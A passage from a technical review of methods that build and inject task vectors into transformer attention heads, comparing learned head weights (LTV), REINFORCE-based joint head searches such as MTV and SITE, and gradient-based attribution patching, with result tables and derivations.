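The language experiments compare LTV with other methods on 15 tasks in GPT-J. Twelve are abstractive, and the other three ask for a person, location or organisation named in a sentence (named-entity recognition, or NER). For each task, the table gives the percentage of 256 sampled queries for which the first token was correct. The 95 per cent margin of error is about six points in most cells, and the last row averages the 15 tasks.

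| Task | Zero-shot: FV | Zero-shot: ICV | Zero-shot: LTV | Five-shot: no vector | Five-shot: FV | Five-shot: LTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 30.1 | 33.6 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 71.1 |
| Antonyms | 35.2 | 46.4 | 53.5 | 37.5 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 23.0 | 28.9 | 41.0 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| English-French | 23.4 | 40.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| English-Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 36.7 | 50.4 | 53.9 |
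| Landmark to country | 60.9 | 62.7 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 76.2 |
| Person to instrument | 11.3 | 17.1 | 33.2 | 52.7 | 48.4 | 60.5 |
| Person to occupation | 4.3 | 17.2 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 49.6 |
| Person to sport | 2.7 | 12.9 | 16.0 | 85.5 | 86.3 | 89.5 |
| Product to company | 29.3 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 62.5 | 74.2 |
| Sentiment | 0.0 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 74.6 | 69.5 | 94.5 |
| Synonyms | 2.7 | 14.2 | 18.8 | 6.2 | 10.5 | 40.6 |
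| NER-person | 48.8 | 49.9 | 58.2 | 11.7 | 56.2 | 79.3 |
| NER-location | 37.9 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 23.4 | 43.4 | 57.4 |
| NER-organisation | 48.8 | 52.5 | 64.1 | 16.8 | 50.8 | 75.0 |
| Average | 24.5 | 31.1 | 41.2 | 42.5 | 53.3 | 65.6 |

LTV has the highest accuracy in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and Saglam and colleagues count 19 in which its lead over every alternative is statistically significant. Besides the function vector, the alternatives include Hendel and colleagues' task vectors and a refinement of them called state vectors. On zero-shot antonyms, LTV reaches 53.5 per cent against 35.2 per cent for the function vector, and on English-French translation 53.5 against 23.4. The function vector beats LTV only on zero-shot NER-location, by 37.9 to 27.3.

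The count of 19 depends on a lenient rule that treats a lead as significant if LTV's mean lies above the other methods' intervals, without allowing for the uncertainty in LTV's own mean. A standard test of the difference between two means, treating the samples as independent, reduces the count to 14. LTV's lead on zero-shot antonyms is no longer significant, because in-context vectors reach 46.4 per cent. In-context vectors are the best alternative on 11 of the 15 zero-shot tasks, so comparing LTV only with the function vector overstates its lead. Like LTV, in-context vectors have a separate vector for every layer, so some of LTV's gain may come from where it injects its vectors rather than from the weights.

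The five-shot columns very likely report accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels. Saglam and colleagues write that they shuffle labels in the language experiments, but do not say whether they did so for these rows. On NER-organisation, the unmodified model gets 16.8 per cent with five demonstrations and 21.9 per cent with none, and correctly labelled demonstrations would be unlikely to make it worse. On NER-person, adding the function vector raises accuracy from 11.7 to 56.2 per cent, an implausible jump if the demonstrations already showed the task. If the labels are shuffled, the columns show how well each vector restores accuracy when the demonstrations are mislabelled, and LTV's 65.6 per cent average is no evidence that it beats ordinary in-context learning.

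It would also mean LTV was tested in these columns on the same kind of prompt it was trained on. The zero-shot columns are the better test, and LTV's average lead over the function vector is larger there (16.7 points against 12.3). But its accuracy is much lower without demonstrations. On sentiment, it falls from 94.5 per cent with five shuffled demonstrations to 10.9 per cent with none. Shuffled demonstrations still show that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", so training on them does little to make the weights supply that information. This might also explain why, on NER-location, LTV is well ahead of the function vector with shuffled demonstrations but behind it without them. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, LTV does better without demonstrations, scoring 41.0 per cent zero-shot and 21.1 per cent with them. The lower score is about what guessing would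 give, but it is counted as one of the 29 wins.

### Is the function vector baseline a fair one?

Todd and colleagues report zero-shot scores for the function vector, presumably in GPT-J, of 48.2 per cent on antonyms and 44.7 per cent on English-French. The LTV comparison gives the function vector lower scores of 35.2 and 23.4 per cent. Some of the gap is to be expected, because Todd and colleagues keep only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, while Saglam and colleagues count every query, which they regard as fairer.

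A rough calculation shows how much the filter could explain. Suppose that the model answers a share $q$ of all queries correctly with ten demonstrations. If the function vector succeeds on 44.7 per cent of those, its accuracy over all queries should be at least $0.447\,q$, even if it fails on all the rest. An unfiltered score of 23.4 per cent would then require

$$q \le \frac{0.234}{0.447} \approx 0.52$$

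But in the five-shot column, GPT-J translates 52.0 per cent of words correctly without the function vector and 71.9 per cent with it. If those prompts have shuffled labels, ten proper demonstrations should beat 52 per cent. At $q = 0.72$, the function vector should score at least 32 per cent. The same calculation for antonyms requires $q$ to be no more than 0.73, which is plausible. So the filter may explain the gap on antonyms, but probably not the whole gap on translation. Todd and colleagues found that dropping the filter changes little, which would make both gaps harder to explain. Differences in the number of demonstrations or in the sampled words might also contribute.

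LTV would probably keep its lead against a stronger baseline. On translation, it scored 53.5 per cent over all queries, while the function vector scored 44.7 per cent on the easier, filtered set. The same comparison on antonyms gives LTV a lead of about five points, which is within the margin of error.

The other baselines, task vectors and state vectors, have a different disadvantage. They come from the token that separates an input from its output, such as "→". The prompts here put a question and its answer on separate lines, so Saglam and colleagues used the line break as the separator. The line break may be a poor place to look for the task, because the model makes its prediction later, after "A:".

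LTV fits its weights to thousands of correct answers for the task on which it is tested. The function vector is not fitted to the task in this way, so an advantage for LTV is not surprising. The appendix describes drawing the 256 test queries at random but does not mention keeping their words out of training. This matters because the antonym data contain only 2,398 pairs and the sentiment data only 1,167 sentences. With 448 weights, LTV cannot memorise many individual answers, so overlap alone is unlikely to explain gains of 20 or 30 points, though it could still inflate them. The word tasks still need a comparison with another method trained on the same data, such as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that Saglam and colleagues tried only on regression.

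### Replications and related methods

No one seems to have independently replicated these results or tested LTV on language models newer than GPT-J, which dates from 2021. Later researchers have instead developed related methods. In *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) also use gradients to identify the heads that matter for a task, and apply their method to open-ended generation, reasoning and language understanding. They observe that earlier methods of injecting stored activations had not consistently outperformed either fine-tuning or ordinary demonstrations. On word tasks, LTV has met the lower standard of outperforming other stored vectors.

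*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* trains the task vector directly instead of building it from head outputs. It calls the results Learned Task Vectors and also abbreviates them to LTV, which can cause confusion. These vectors are more accurate than extracted ones and work at arbitrary layers and positions, including in prompts that already have demonstrations. If accuracy is all that matters, this weakens the case for learning head weights, since a freely trained vector can take any value that a weighted sum can take and many more. A weighted sum still has the advantage of being built from outputs the model produced while processing demonstrations. How much this matters depends on whether the learned weights reflect how the model uses its heads.

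## The case for searching for heads that work together

A learned weight lets one head cancel what another writes, so LTV partly accounts for how heads combine. Hojel and colleagues and Huang and colleagues instead put each stored output back at full strength and search for the set of heads, or head mask, that together give the lowest loss.

### Where a ranking goes wrong

In the invented example from earlier, replacing the output of head A alone raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.12. Replacing B alone raises it to 0.11, and C alone to 0.25. Suppose a researcher now replaces two outputs at a time.

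| Heads replaced | Probability of the correct answer | Rise | Sum of the two separate rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| A and C | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| B and C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

A ranking selects heads C and A, which together give 0.26, while a joint search selects A and B, which together give 0.70 even though each has almost no effect alone.

Adding heads one at a time doesn't solve the problem. A search that always adds the best remaining head starts with C, and if it can pick only two heads, it again ends at 0.26. Testing every pair would find A and B, but GPT-J has 100,128 pairs of heads and nearly 15 million sets of three.

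How often real heads behave like A and B is an empirical question. The function vector works fairly well with ten heads that Todd and colleagues scored separately, so the effects of individual heads must be at least somewhat useful for choosing heads in language models.

### The REINFORCE estimator

A mask is discrete, so one can't change it slightly and see which way the loss moves. REINFORCE gets round this by adjusting the probabilities from which it draws masks. Let $m_k$ be 1 if head $k$ receives its stored output and 0 if not. Each $m_k$ is an independent Bernoulli variable, a biased coin that gives 1 with probability

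$$p_k = \sigma(\theta_k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_k}}$$

and the search adjusts the parameters $\theta_k$. If $L(m)$ is the loss with mask $m$, the quantity to minimise is the expected loss over all masks:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_m p_\theta(m)\, L(m)$$

Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_m p_\theta(m)\, L(m)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(m)$$

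which is again an average over masks, so a sample of masks can estimate it. For independent coins,

$$\log p_\theta(m) = \sum_k \left[ m_k \log p_k + (1 - m_k) \log (1 - p_k) \right]$$

and because the derivative of $p_k$ with respect to $\theta_k$ is $p_k(1 - p_k)$,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(m)}{\partial \theta_k} = m_k (1 - p_k) - (1 - m_k)\, p_k = m_k - p_k$$

With $S$ sampled masks, the estimate for head $k$ is therefore the mask value minus the probability, times the loss, averaged over the sample:

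$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k} \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \left( m_k^{(s)} - p_k \right) L\!\left(m^{(s)}\right)$$

This needs only ordinary forward passes through the model and one number, the loss, from each.

The exact gradient can also be written as

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k} = p_k (1 - p_k) \left( \mathbb{E}[L \mid m_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[L \mid m_k = 0] \right)$$

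which makes the comparison with the average indirect effect plain. The AIE measures what a head does when every other head keeps its own output. REINFORCE measures what it does on average across the sets in which it might appear.

### One update, and why it is noisy

Take the three heads with every probability at 0.5 and define the loss as 1 minus the probability of the correct answer. Suppose that the search draws two masks. One contains A and B and has a loss of 0.30, and the other contains only C and has a loss of 0.75. The mean loss is 0.525, so the centred losses are −0.225 and +0.225. The averaged gradients are

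$$A, B: \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ (1 - 0.5)(-0.225) + (0 - 0.5)(0.225) \right] = -0.1125$$
$$C: \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ (0 - 0.5)(-0.225) + (1 - 0.5)(0.225) \right] = +0.1125$$

Gradient descent moves each parameter against its gradient. With a step size of 1, the probabilities of A and B rise to about 0.53 and that of C falls to 0.47.

The amount subtracted from the losses is called a baseline. Since $m_k - p_k$ averages zero, subtracting a constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it can greatly reduce the variance. In this update it happens to make no difference, because each mask contains exactly the heads that the other leaves out. Suppose instead that the search had drawn only the mask with A and B. Without a baseline, the gradient for A would be $0.5 \times 0.30 = +0.15$, and the update would make the best pair less likely, simply because its loss is a positive number. With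 a baseline of 0.525 from earlier masks, the gradient is −0.1125 and the update goes the right way. (Taking the baseline from the same sample reduces the expected gradient by a fraction $1/S$ of its size, which is a half for two masks but only about 3 per cent for 32.)

A baseline doesn't remove the noise. Suppose that replacing all three outputs also gives a probability of 0.70. The exact gradients, averaged over all eight possible masks, are then −0.067 for A, −0.064 for B and −0.027 for C. All three probabilities should therefore rise, but the two-mask estimate for C had the wrong sign. Each mask produces a single loss for all its heads, so separating their contributions takes many samples.

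The search also has to sample A and B in the same mask before it can learn that they work together. If every probability starts at 0.05, only one mask in 400 contains both, and the expected gradient is about three times as large for C as for A, so the search would at first behave much like a ranking.

### Visual task vectors

Hojel and colleagues used this estimator to control MAE-VQGAN, the image model that fills in the missing quarter of a picture grid. For each task, they averaged head outputs over prompts with one demonstration. They then gave the model only the query image and replaced some head outputs with these averages.

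The search chose token positions as well as heads. To keep it manageable, Hojel and colleagues divided the positions into three groups: one summary token, the 49 tokens of the query image, and the 49 placeholder tokens where the answer should appear. The placeholders exist only in the decoder, which is the last 8 of the model's 32 layers. Each layer has 16 heads, so one switch per head and position group makes 768 switches in the encoder and 384 in the decoder, or 1,152 in all.

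Every parameter started at −1, which gave each switch a 0.27 probability of being on, so a typical first mask turned on about 310 switches. At each step, the search drew 32 masks for each of 10 images and updated the parameters using Adam with a learning rate of 0.1. Over 600 steps, it ran the model 192,000 times for one task, close to the 201,600 runs needed to rank GPT-J's heads once for all tasks. A separate multi-task search learned one mask for all the tasks from two images per task, but each task kept its own means.

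The four tasks were separating the foreground from the background (segmentation), brightening an image whose colour values had been halved, colouring a greyscale image, and filling in a masked square. Hojel and colleagues scored segmentation by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true foregrounds divided by the total area they cover, and the other tasks by mean squared error. The table gives averages over four splits of the data, each with 1,000 pairs of prompt and query.

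| Method | Segmentation (higher is better) | Brightening (lower is better) | Colouring (lower is better) | Filling in (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration in the prompt | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Random positions | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |
| Causal mediation, one task | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Causal mediation, multi-task | 0.150 | 1.400 | 1.130 | 1.225 |
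| Greedy search, one task | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| Greedy search, multi-task | 0.323 | 0.515 | 0.568 | 0.605 |
| REINFORCE, one task | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |
| REINFORCE, multi-task | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |

The masks found by REINFORCE for single tasks outperformed a real demonstration on all four tasks, clearly on three and only slightly on segmentation. Causal mediation outperformed random positions in nearly every case but always did worse than the demonstration.

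The greedy search helps explain the gap. It tries 100 random masks within the 17 layers whose activations vary most between tasks, keeps the best one, and then goes layer by layer, flipping switches in the mask and keeping the flip that helps most. It tests each flip with the rest of the mask in place, so it evaluates whole sets of heads jointly, as the other successful method does. It did far better than causal mediation.

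The comparison somewhat favours REINFORCE, though. For causal mediation, Hojel and colleagues always selected the top 25 per cent of activations, whereas REINFORCE could select any number. Replacing a quarter of an image model's activations with averages may erase much of the information it needs about the query image, so a ranking with a tuned cut-off might have done better. REINFORCE also used about 17 times as many runs as the 11,520 needed to score 1,152 switches on 10 images.

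### Whole heads were too coarse

Hojel and colleagues repeated the single-task search, varying whether it switched a head's output at each token separately, at each group of tokens, or at all tokens together.

| Unit of the search | Segmentation | Brightening | Colouring | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.350 | 0.495 | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| Groups of tokens | 0.338 | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.480 |
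| Whole heads | 0.245 | 0.942 | 0.857 | 0.885 |

Choosing whole heads did worse on every task than giving the model one demonstration, and on segmentation and colouring it was little better than causal mediation. So in this model, a mask over heads alone isn't enough, however good the search. This could be because an image model has to keep the query image at some positions while it receives the task at others.

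The main single-task results appear to be the better of the first two rows for each task. Using groups of tokens for every task gives a segmentation score of 0.338, the same as with one demonstration. The other three tasks improve with either row.

Restricting the search to one part of the network shows where the replacements matter. On segmentation, REINFORCE reached an average of 0.125 with the encoder alone, 0.31 with the decoder alone, and 0.325 with both, so the decoder's eight layers account for almost all of the result. Hojel and colleagues conclude that the task representation spreads across both parts. The greedy search supports this better, with 0.26 for the decoder alone and 0.32 for both.

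Putting a demonstration back in the prompt adds little once the mask is in place. It improved filling in from 0.480 to 0.454 (lower is better) but made the other three tasks slightly worse. That the method beats a single example is less surprising than it may seem, because the means already combine many demonstrations and the mask comes from a search against correct answers.

The supplement also has a small trial on a language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with no demonstrations in the prompt. The joint search reached 86.3 per cent on naming a landmark's country, 98.3 per cent on past tenses and 95.2 per cent on capitals. Causal mediation reached 69.1, 88.0 and 82.5 per cent, and prompting with ten demonstrations reached 88.0, 96.7 and 95.1 per cent. Hojel and colleagues took the causal mediation figures from earlier work by Todd and colleagues, who add one summed vector at a single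 layer, so the two methods differ in how they inject the task as well as in which heads they choose. Three easy tasks are also too few to support a general claim. Still, the gain of 10 to 17 points over causal mediation suggests that the advantage isn't limited to image models.

### Many demonstrations and a separate mask

Huang and colleagues applied the search to models that process both images and text. Their method, MTV, has three steps. First, it runs the model on many prompts that each contain a few demonstrations, and averages each head's output at the last token. With four demonstrations in each of 100 prompts, the averages use 400 demonstrations, far more than would fit in one prompt.

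Next, MTV learns a mask on different examples in the same format as the final task. If users will ask questions without demonstrations, these examples contain none either. MTV draws 32 masks for each of 100 examples, for a total of 3,200 runs, a sixtieth of the number the visual search used. After each example, it updates the probabilities using the model's loss on the first token of the correct answer. Last, it draws one mask from the learned distribution and, for each new query, replaces the outputs of the heads chosen by that mask.

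The main tests are VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, and OK-VQA, whose questions require knowledge from outside the picture. The accuracies below are for Qwen-VL, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

| Method | VizWiz | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 35.2% | 58.6% |
| Function vector | 36.4% | 59.0% |
| Visual task vectors | 37.0% | 58.9% |
| MTV | 45.6% | 62.0% |

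The method of Hojel and colleagues, in the third row, also searches with REINFORCE but did no better here than the function vector, so these results don't show that joint search is better than ranking in general. Huang and colleagues credit MTV's lead to separating the values from the locations. MTV computes the mean activations from many-shot prompts and chooses the mask using prompts in the final format.

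Even that explanation is hard to isolate, because the baselines had other disadvantages. Huang and colleagues gave the visual method one-demonstration prompts and only 10 iterations for both the means and the mask, whereas the original used 600 search steps. They added the function vector at layer 20 without searching for a better layer, although Todd and colleagues had found that it works best about a third of the way through a model, or around layer 11 of 32. In *Where and What Matters*, Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025) later reported quite different scores for the function vector on the same model, 40.5 per cent on VizWiz and 52.8 per cent on OK-VQA. The table therefore shows that MTV as a whole works better than these two adaptations, but it is not a clean test of joint search.

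MTV's gains also depend on the task. Huang and colleagues tested three more models of about the same size, and on VizWiz MTV added 15 to 27 points to the scores these models got without demonstrations. It beat eight ordinary demonstrations on all four models, though only narrowly on Qwen-VL (45.6 to 44.3 per cent). On OK-VQA, MTV added about one point for two of the other models and eight for the third, VILA. On Qwen-VL, it scored 62.0 per cent, the same as four ordinary demonstrations.

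They also tested a choice between two species of flower or bird, with one example of each in the prompt, using species that were not used to build the representation. MTV raised Qwen-VL's accuracy from 55.0 to 78.1 per cent on flowers and from 56.5 to 80.0 per cent on birds. Qwen-VL had started barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so MTV may have taught it more about how to use the two examples than about flowers. The other models, which started between 82 and 89 per cent, gained one to six points.

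### How much the mask contributes

One of MTV's side experiments, in which Huang and colleagues computed the means for VILA from a single prompt with four demonstrations, is informative about the search. This version scored 57.4 per cent on VizWiz and 40.0 per cent on OK-VQA, compared with 55.2 and 40.6 per cent using means from 100 prompts. Placing four demonstrations in the prompt in the usual way gave only 39.3 and 35.6 per cent.

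For VILA, taking the values from 400 demonstrations worked no better than taking them from four. If the mask still came from 100 labelled examples, as in the main experiments, much of the useful information probably came from the choice of heads. That would favour searching for a good set of heads, but it would weaken the idea that MTV works by compressing hundreds of demonstrations into its mean activations.

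Qwen-VL behaved differently. With 100 prompts each time, its VizWiz accuracy rose from about 45 per cent with four demonstrations per prompt to 50.4 per cent with eight and 56.4 per cent with 25. Choosing the demonstrations for quality instead of at random raised accuracy with four demonstrations from 45.6 to 58.1 per cent. The values clearly matter in this model, but neither result shows which part of MTV matters more in general.

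In a brief text-only test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 76.7 per cent on English-Spanish translation with MTV and 68.5 per cent with ordinary prompts containing 400 demonstrations. On antonyms, it scored 61.7 per cent with MTV and 57.6 per cent with the ordinary prompts.

### From 2024 to the present

Both methods date from 2024. Later methods still search for a set of heads, but change how the search runs or limit what it is used to choose.

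Park and colleagues replaced REINFORCE with gradient descent. Their method, SITE, gives each head a number $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1 and blends the head's own output $a_k$ with its stored mean $\bar a_k$:

$$a_k \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_k)\, a_k + \alpha_k\, \bar a_k$$

When every $\alpha_k$ is 0 or 1, this is exactly an MTV mask. Between those values the loss changes smoothly, so backpropagation can compute a separate gradient for each head, whereas REINFORCE uses only one loss per mask. Every $\alpha_k$ starts at 0.5, and the search takes 400 steps.

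On Llama 3.1 8B, the three methods scored as follows, with no demonstrations in the test prompts except in the last row.

| Method | 57 word and list tasks | Language inference (ANLI) | Expert questions (MMLU-Pro) | Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | 33.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 17.8% |
| MTV | 73.2% | 34.7% | 34.1% | 42.5% |
| SITE | 90.0% | 47.3% | 38.8% | 58.0% |
| Ten demonstrations | 76.8% | 44.0% | 36.5% | 47.2% |

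MTV does worse than ten ordinary demonstrations on all four benchmarks, while SITE does better. Both methods put stored means back into chosen heads, so the gap is probably due largely to SITE's better search. But the methods also differ in other ways. SITE changes the outputs only once, at the last token of the prompt, while Park and colleagues describe MTV as intervening at several positions.

SITE's head weights end up close to 0 or 1, and when Park and colleagues rounded them, accuracy on the 57 tasks was still 88.9 per cent. Replacing all the other heads gave 3.7 per cent, which is below the model's 9.9 per cent with no intervention. The stored outputs are the same in both cases, so whether they help or do harm depends on which heads receive them. This is good evidence for the main claim behind joint search. The rounding result also shows that fractional weights are almost unnecessary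 when the heads are well chosen.

*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* adapts MTV to confidential data such as medical images. It uses differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the probability of what the system releases. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets this limit, and smaller values give stronger privacy. The method splits the records into 100 separate chunks, limits the size of the head outputs from each chunk, averages them, and adds random noise once. Anyone can then use the noisy means for any number of queries without further loss of privacy.

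The mask also needs privacy protection, because it depends on labelled examples. One version runs REINFORCE on similar public data instead of the private records. The other runs it on the private records, draws 2,000 masks from the learned distribution, keeps the 12 most frequent, and picks among them using noisy scores. The search that produces those 12 masks adds no noise, so the shortlist's privacy is less clear than the final choice's.

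At $\varepsilon = 1$, the public-data version scored 50.4 per cent on VizWiz with Qwen-VL, against 54.6 per cent for MTV without privacy and about 35 per cent for the plain model, so it kept most of the gain. The experiments also test ordinary MTV independently, with mixed results. On TextVQA, which asks about text in images, MTV lowered Qwen-VL's accuracy by 4.5 points but raised VILA's by 4.3. On flowers, the noisy version reached 96.2 per cent and ordinary MTV 76.8, so the plain means were far from the best values to put back. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* attributes this mainly to MTV's weak results on two-way choices, and suggests that limiting extreme activations may also help.

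Joint search is also used outside task vectors. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) uses it to decide which heads to switch off so that a language model ranks the right answer above a misleading one in its prompt. To make the mask trainable, the search uses a Gumbel-Sigmoid relaxation, which adds random noise to each head's parameter and squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The search rounds this value to 0 or 1 when it runs the model, but uses the slope of the unrounded value to compute gradients. Like SITE, this gives each head its own gradient, though rounding makes that gradient approximate. The search then ranks the heads by their learned scores and keeps the top 80. Unlike AIE scores, these scores come from training all the heads together.

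### Noise, labels and the final draw

REINFORCE needs no gradient from the model, but its own gradient estimates are noisy. We can roughly calculate the noise by assuming that the losses are centred and the masks independent. In one step of the visual search, with 320 runs and probabilities of 0.27, the random error in a switch's gradient is as large as the gradient itself if turning that switch on changes the average loss by an eighth of the loss's standard deviation. With MTV's 32 runs per step and probabilities near 0.5, the same is true for a change of about a third of a standard deviation. Few heads out of a thousand are likely to matter that much, so the search relies on small effects adding up over many steps, and MTV takes only 100 steps.

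Ma and colleagues subtract a moving average of recent rewards as a baseline and divide by the rewards' moving standard deviation. Hojel and colleagues' update rule and the pseudocode for MTV have no baseline. The MTV pseudocode also takes the gradient of the average loss directly, leaving out the $\log p_\theta$ term. Without that term, a loss computed from sampled masks has no gradient with respect to $\theta$.

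Ma and colleagues report that repeated runs of MTV choose inconsistent heads, and that some of the chosen heads have little or no effect on the answer. Both findings follow from the estimator. If a head doesn't affect the loss, its expected gradient is zero, so its probability stays near its random starting value and it enters the mask by chance. A penalty on the size of the mask, such as the one in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, would remove these heads. Inconsistency need not harm accuracy, since many different sets may work equally well. When Huang and colleagues repeated MTV with five random seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. But inconsistency does mean that a head's presence in one mask is weak evidence that the model uses that head for the task.

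The search's running time is a lesser objection. Ma and colleagues measured 6,000 seconds for MTV's search on VizWiz, against 88 seconds for their own method, which chooses locations by how much each head's output changes when demonstrations are present. They still use REINFORCE, but only to choose which of 16 stored vectors to insert at each location. The private version's search takes between two and five hours. For a single task, however, ranking heads one at a time can be slower than searching. Park and colleagues found that, on a news-classification task, building the function vector and answering 1,000 queries took 270 minutes, against 42 for MTV and 22 for SITE. A researcher with many tasks could reuse the function vector's ranking. MTV normally runs a new search for each task, although Huang and colleagues had some success reusing one task's mask on a similar task.

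Every joint search also needs labelled answers, in addition to the demonstrations used to compute the means. The amount ranges from 10 images in the visual search to 100 examples for MTV's mask, and Park and colleagues found that 30 to 50 examples were generally enough for SITE. These are far fewer than the 10,000 samples per task that Saglam and colleagues report for LTV. But someone who has only the four or five demonstrations of an ordinary prompt can't run the search, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that MTV may be impractical where data are scarce. Someone who does have labelled answers could also consider fine-tuning.

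Finally, both methods of 2024 draw their mask at random from the learned distribution, so chance still affects which heads are chosen after the search has finished. If a model has 1,024 heads and the more probable choice for each has a probability of 99 per cent, a random draw will go against that choice for about ten heads. At 90 per cent, it will do so for about a hundred. If some of the heads work only in pairs, losing one member of a pair could matter a great deal. The private version's shortlist of the most frequent masks works only if the probabilities are even closer to certainty, because at 99 per cent per head, 2,000 draws would almost never produce the same mask twice. Turning on every head with a probability above 0.5 would avoid the final draw. Ma and colleagues do the equivalent for their stored vectors, keeping the most probable candidate at each location.

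## The case for cheaper ways to rank heads

Replacing head outputs one at a time and searching over sets of heads are both slow. Most of the runs needed for an AIE ranking test heads that have almost no effect. Several researchers have therefore ranked heads with scores that need only one or two ordinary passes per prompt. Some use gradients to predict the effect of replacing a head's output. Others measure how much a head's output changes when the prompt contains a task, without checking how the change affects the answer.

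### A gradient in place of hundreds of runs

A gradient can predict the effect of replacing each head's output without making any of the replacements. Take a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ and treat the probability of the correct answer as a function $g$ of one head's output $a$, with later layers responding as usual. To first order,

$$g(\bar a) - g(a) \approx (\bar a - a) \cdot \nabla g(a)$$

The left side is the head's causal indirect effect, so

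$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) \approx \left(\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - a_{\ell j}(\tilde p)\right) \cdot \frac{\partial f(\tilde p)[y]}{\partial a_{\ell j}}$$

Attribution patching estimates each head's effect using the head's current output and its gradient. One forward pass gives every output and one backward pass gives every gradient, whether the model has 400 heads or 5,000.

It assumes that the probability changes in a straight line. In the invented example from earlier, replacing head C's output raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.25. Suppose that the probability is a logistic function $\sigma(z)$ and that the replacement raises $z$ from −2.20 to −1.10. The slope at the starting point is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the estimate is

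$$0.09 \times 1.10 \approx 0.10$$

which is a third below the true effect of 0.15. For heads A and B the estimates are 0.018 and 0.010, close to their true effects of 0.02 and 0.01, so the ranking stays the same. The estimate can fail badly where the response is flat at first. If a later head's attention has settled firmly on the wrong position, a slight change in what it reads makes no difference and the gradient is near zero, yet the full replacement might redirect it.

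At best, the estimate reproduces the AIE, including its omissions, so it does not help find heads that work only in pairs. In the example, replacing heads A and B together produced a rise of 0.60, but the estimate predicts only 0.028 because it is linear.

### How close the estimate comes

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) compared the estimate with an exact score much like Todd and colleagues' AIE. Each prompt gave the model seven words in a pattern such as AAABAAA, and the model had to supply the eighth. The corrupted prompts scrambled the pattern. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has 5,120 heads, the estimated and exact effects correlated at 0.983, and the two top-20 lists shared 95 per cent of their heads.

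Pinier and colleagues then used the estimate for 16 more models. Across all 17, removing the top-ranked 12.5 per cent of heads lowered accuracy by about 43 percentage points more than removing the same number at random. So the estimate finds heads that these models need, although only the first model has an exact ranking to compare it with.

A test on single decisions gave a lower figure. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied how Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 heads, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. For ten decisions on one summary, Saha Roy replaced each head's output in turn with its average over the document and measured the change in the model's preference for the token it had chosen. The gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with these exact effects. The top 20 heads by gradient estimate included 16 of the exact top 20 and had 92 per cent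 of that group's effect. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.51, perhaps because most effects were too small to distinguish from numerical noise.

An earlier version of the same code had reached a correlation of 0.36, and its top 20 heads recovered 48 per cent of the effect. It mistakenly detached each layer's head outputs from the computation graph, so gradients could not flow back through later attention layers. Each head's score therefore included its direct effect on the output but not its effect through later heads. Saha Roy noticed the fault only when scores at earlier token positions came out as zero. After the fix, a new ranking for one kind of decision shared 30 of its top 40 heads with the old one, and two heads from layer 27 of 40 entered the top eight.

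The same mistake could do more damage in work on function vectors. GPT-J's mediation set lies mostly in the early-middle layers, so its heads probably act largely through what later layers do with their outputs. A ranking built on cut gradients shows no obvious sign of the error, so researchers would find it only by checking the ranking against some exact replacements.

The two correlations are not directly comparable. Pinier and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many prompts, which lets errors on individual prompts cancel, while Saha Roy looked at ten separate decisions and removed information instead of adding it. The AIE is also an average, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to it. A researcher who wants more certainty can use the estimate to shortlist heads, then measure their exact effects. Saha Roy did this for the first letter of each code, measuring about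 48 heads per decision instead of all 1,600.

### Tracing relevance back to the instruction

Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, use gradients differently, to look for heads that carry information from the words defining the task to the last token. Their prompts describe the task in words, as in "Find the antonym. Q: old A:", and contain no demonstrations.

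Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the model's score for the correct token backwards, dividing it at each step among the inputs that produced it. For a weighted sum $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, input $i$ receives the share $w_i x_i$, which is the input times its gradient. Other operations need special rules, and Pham and colleagues take these from AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers.

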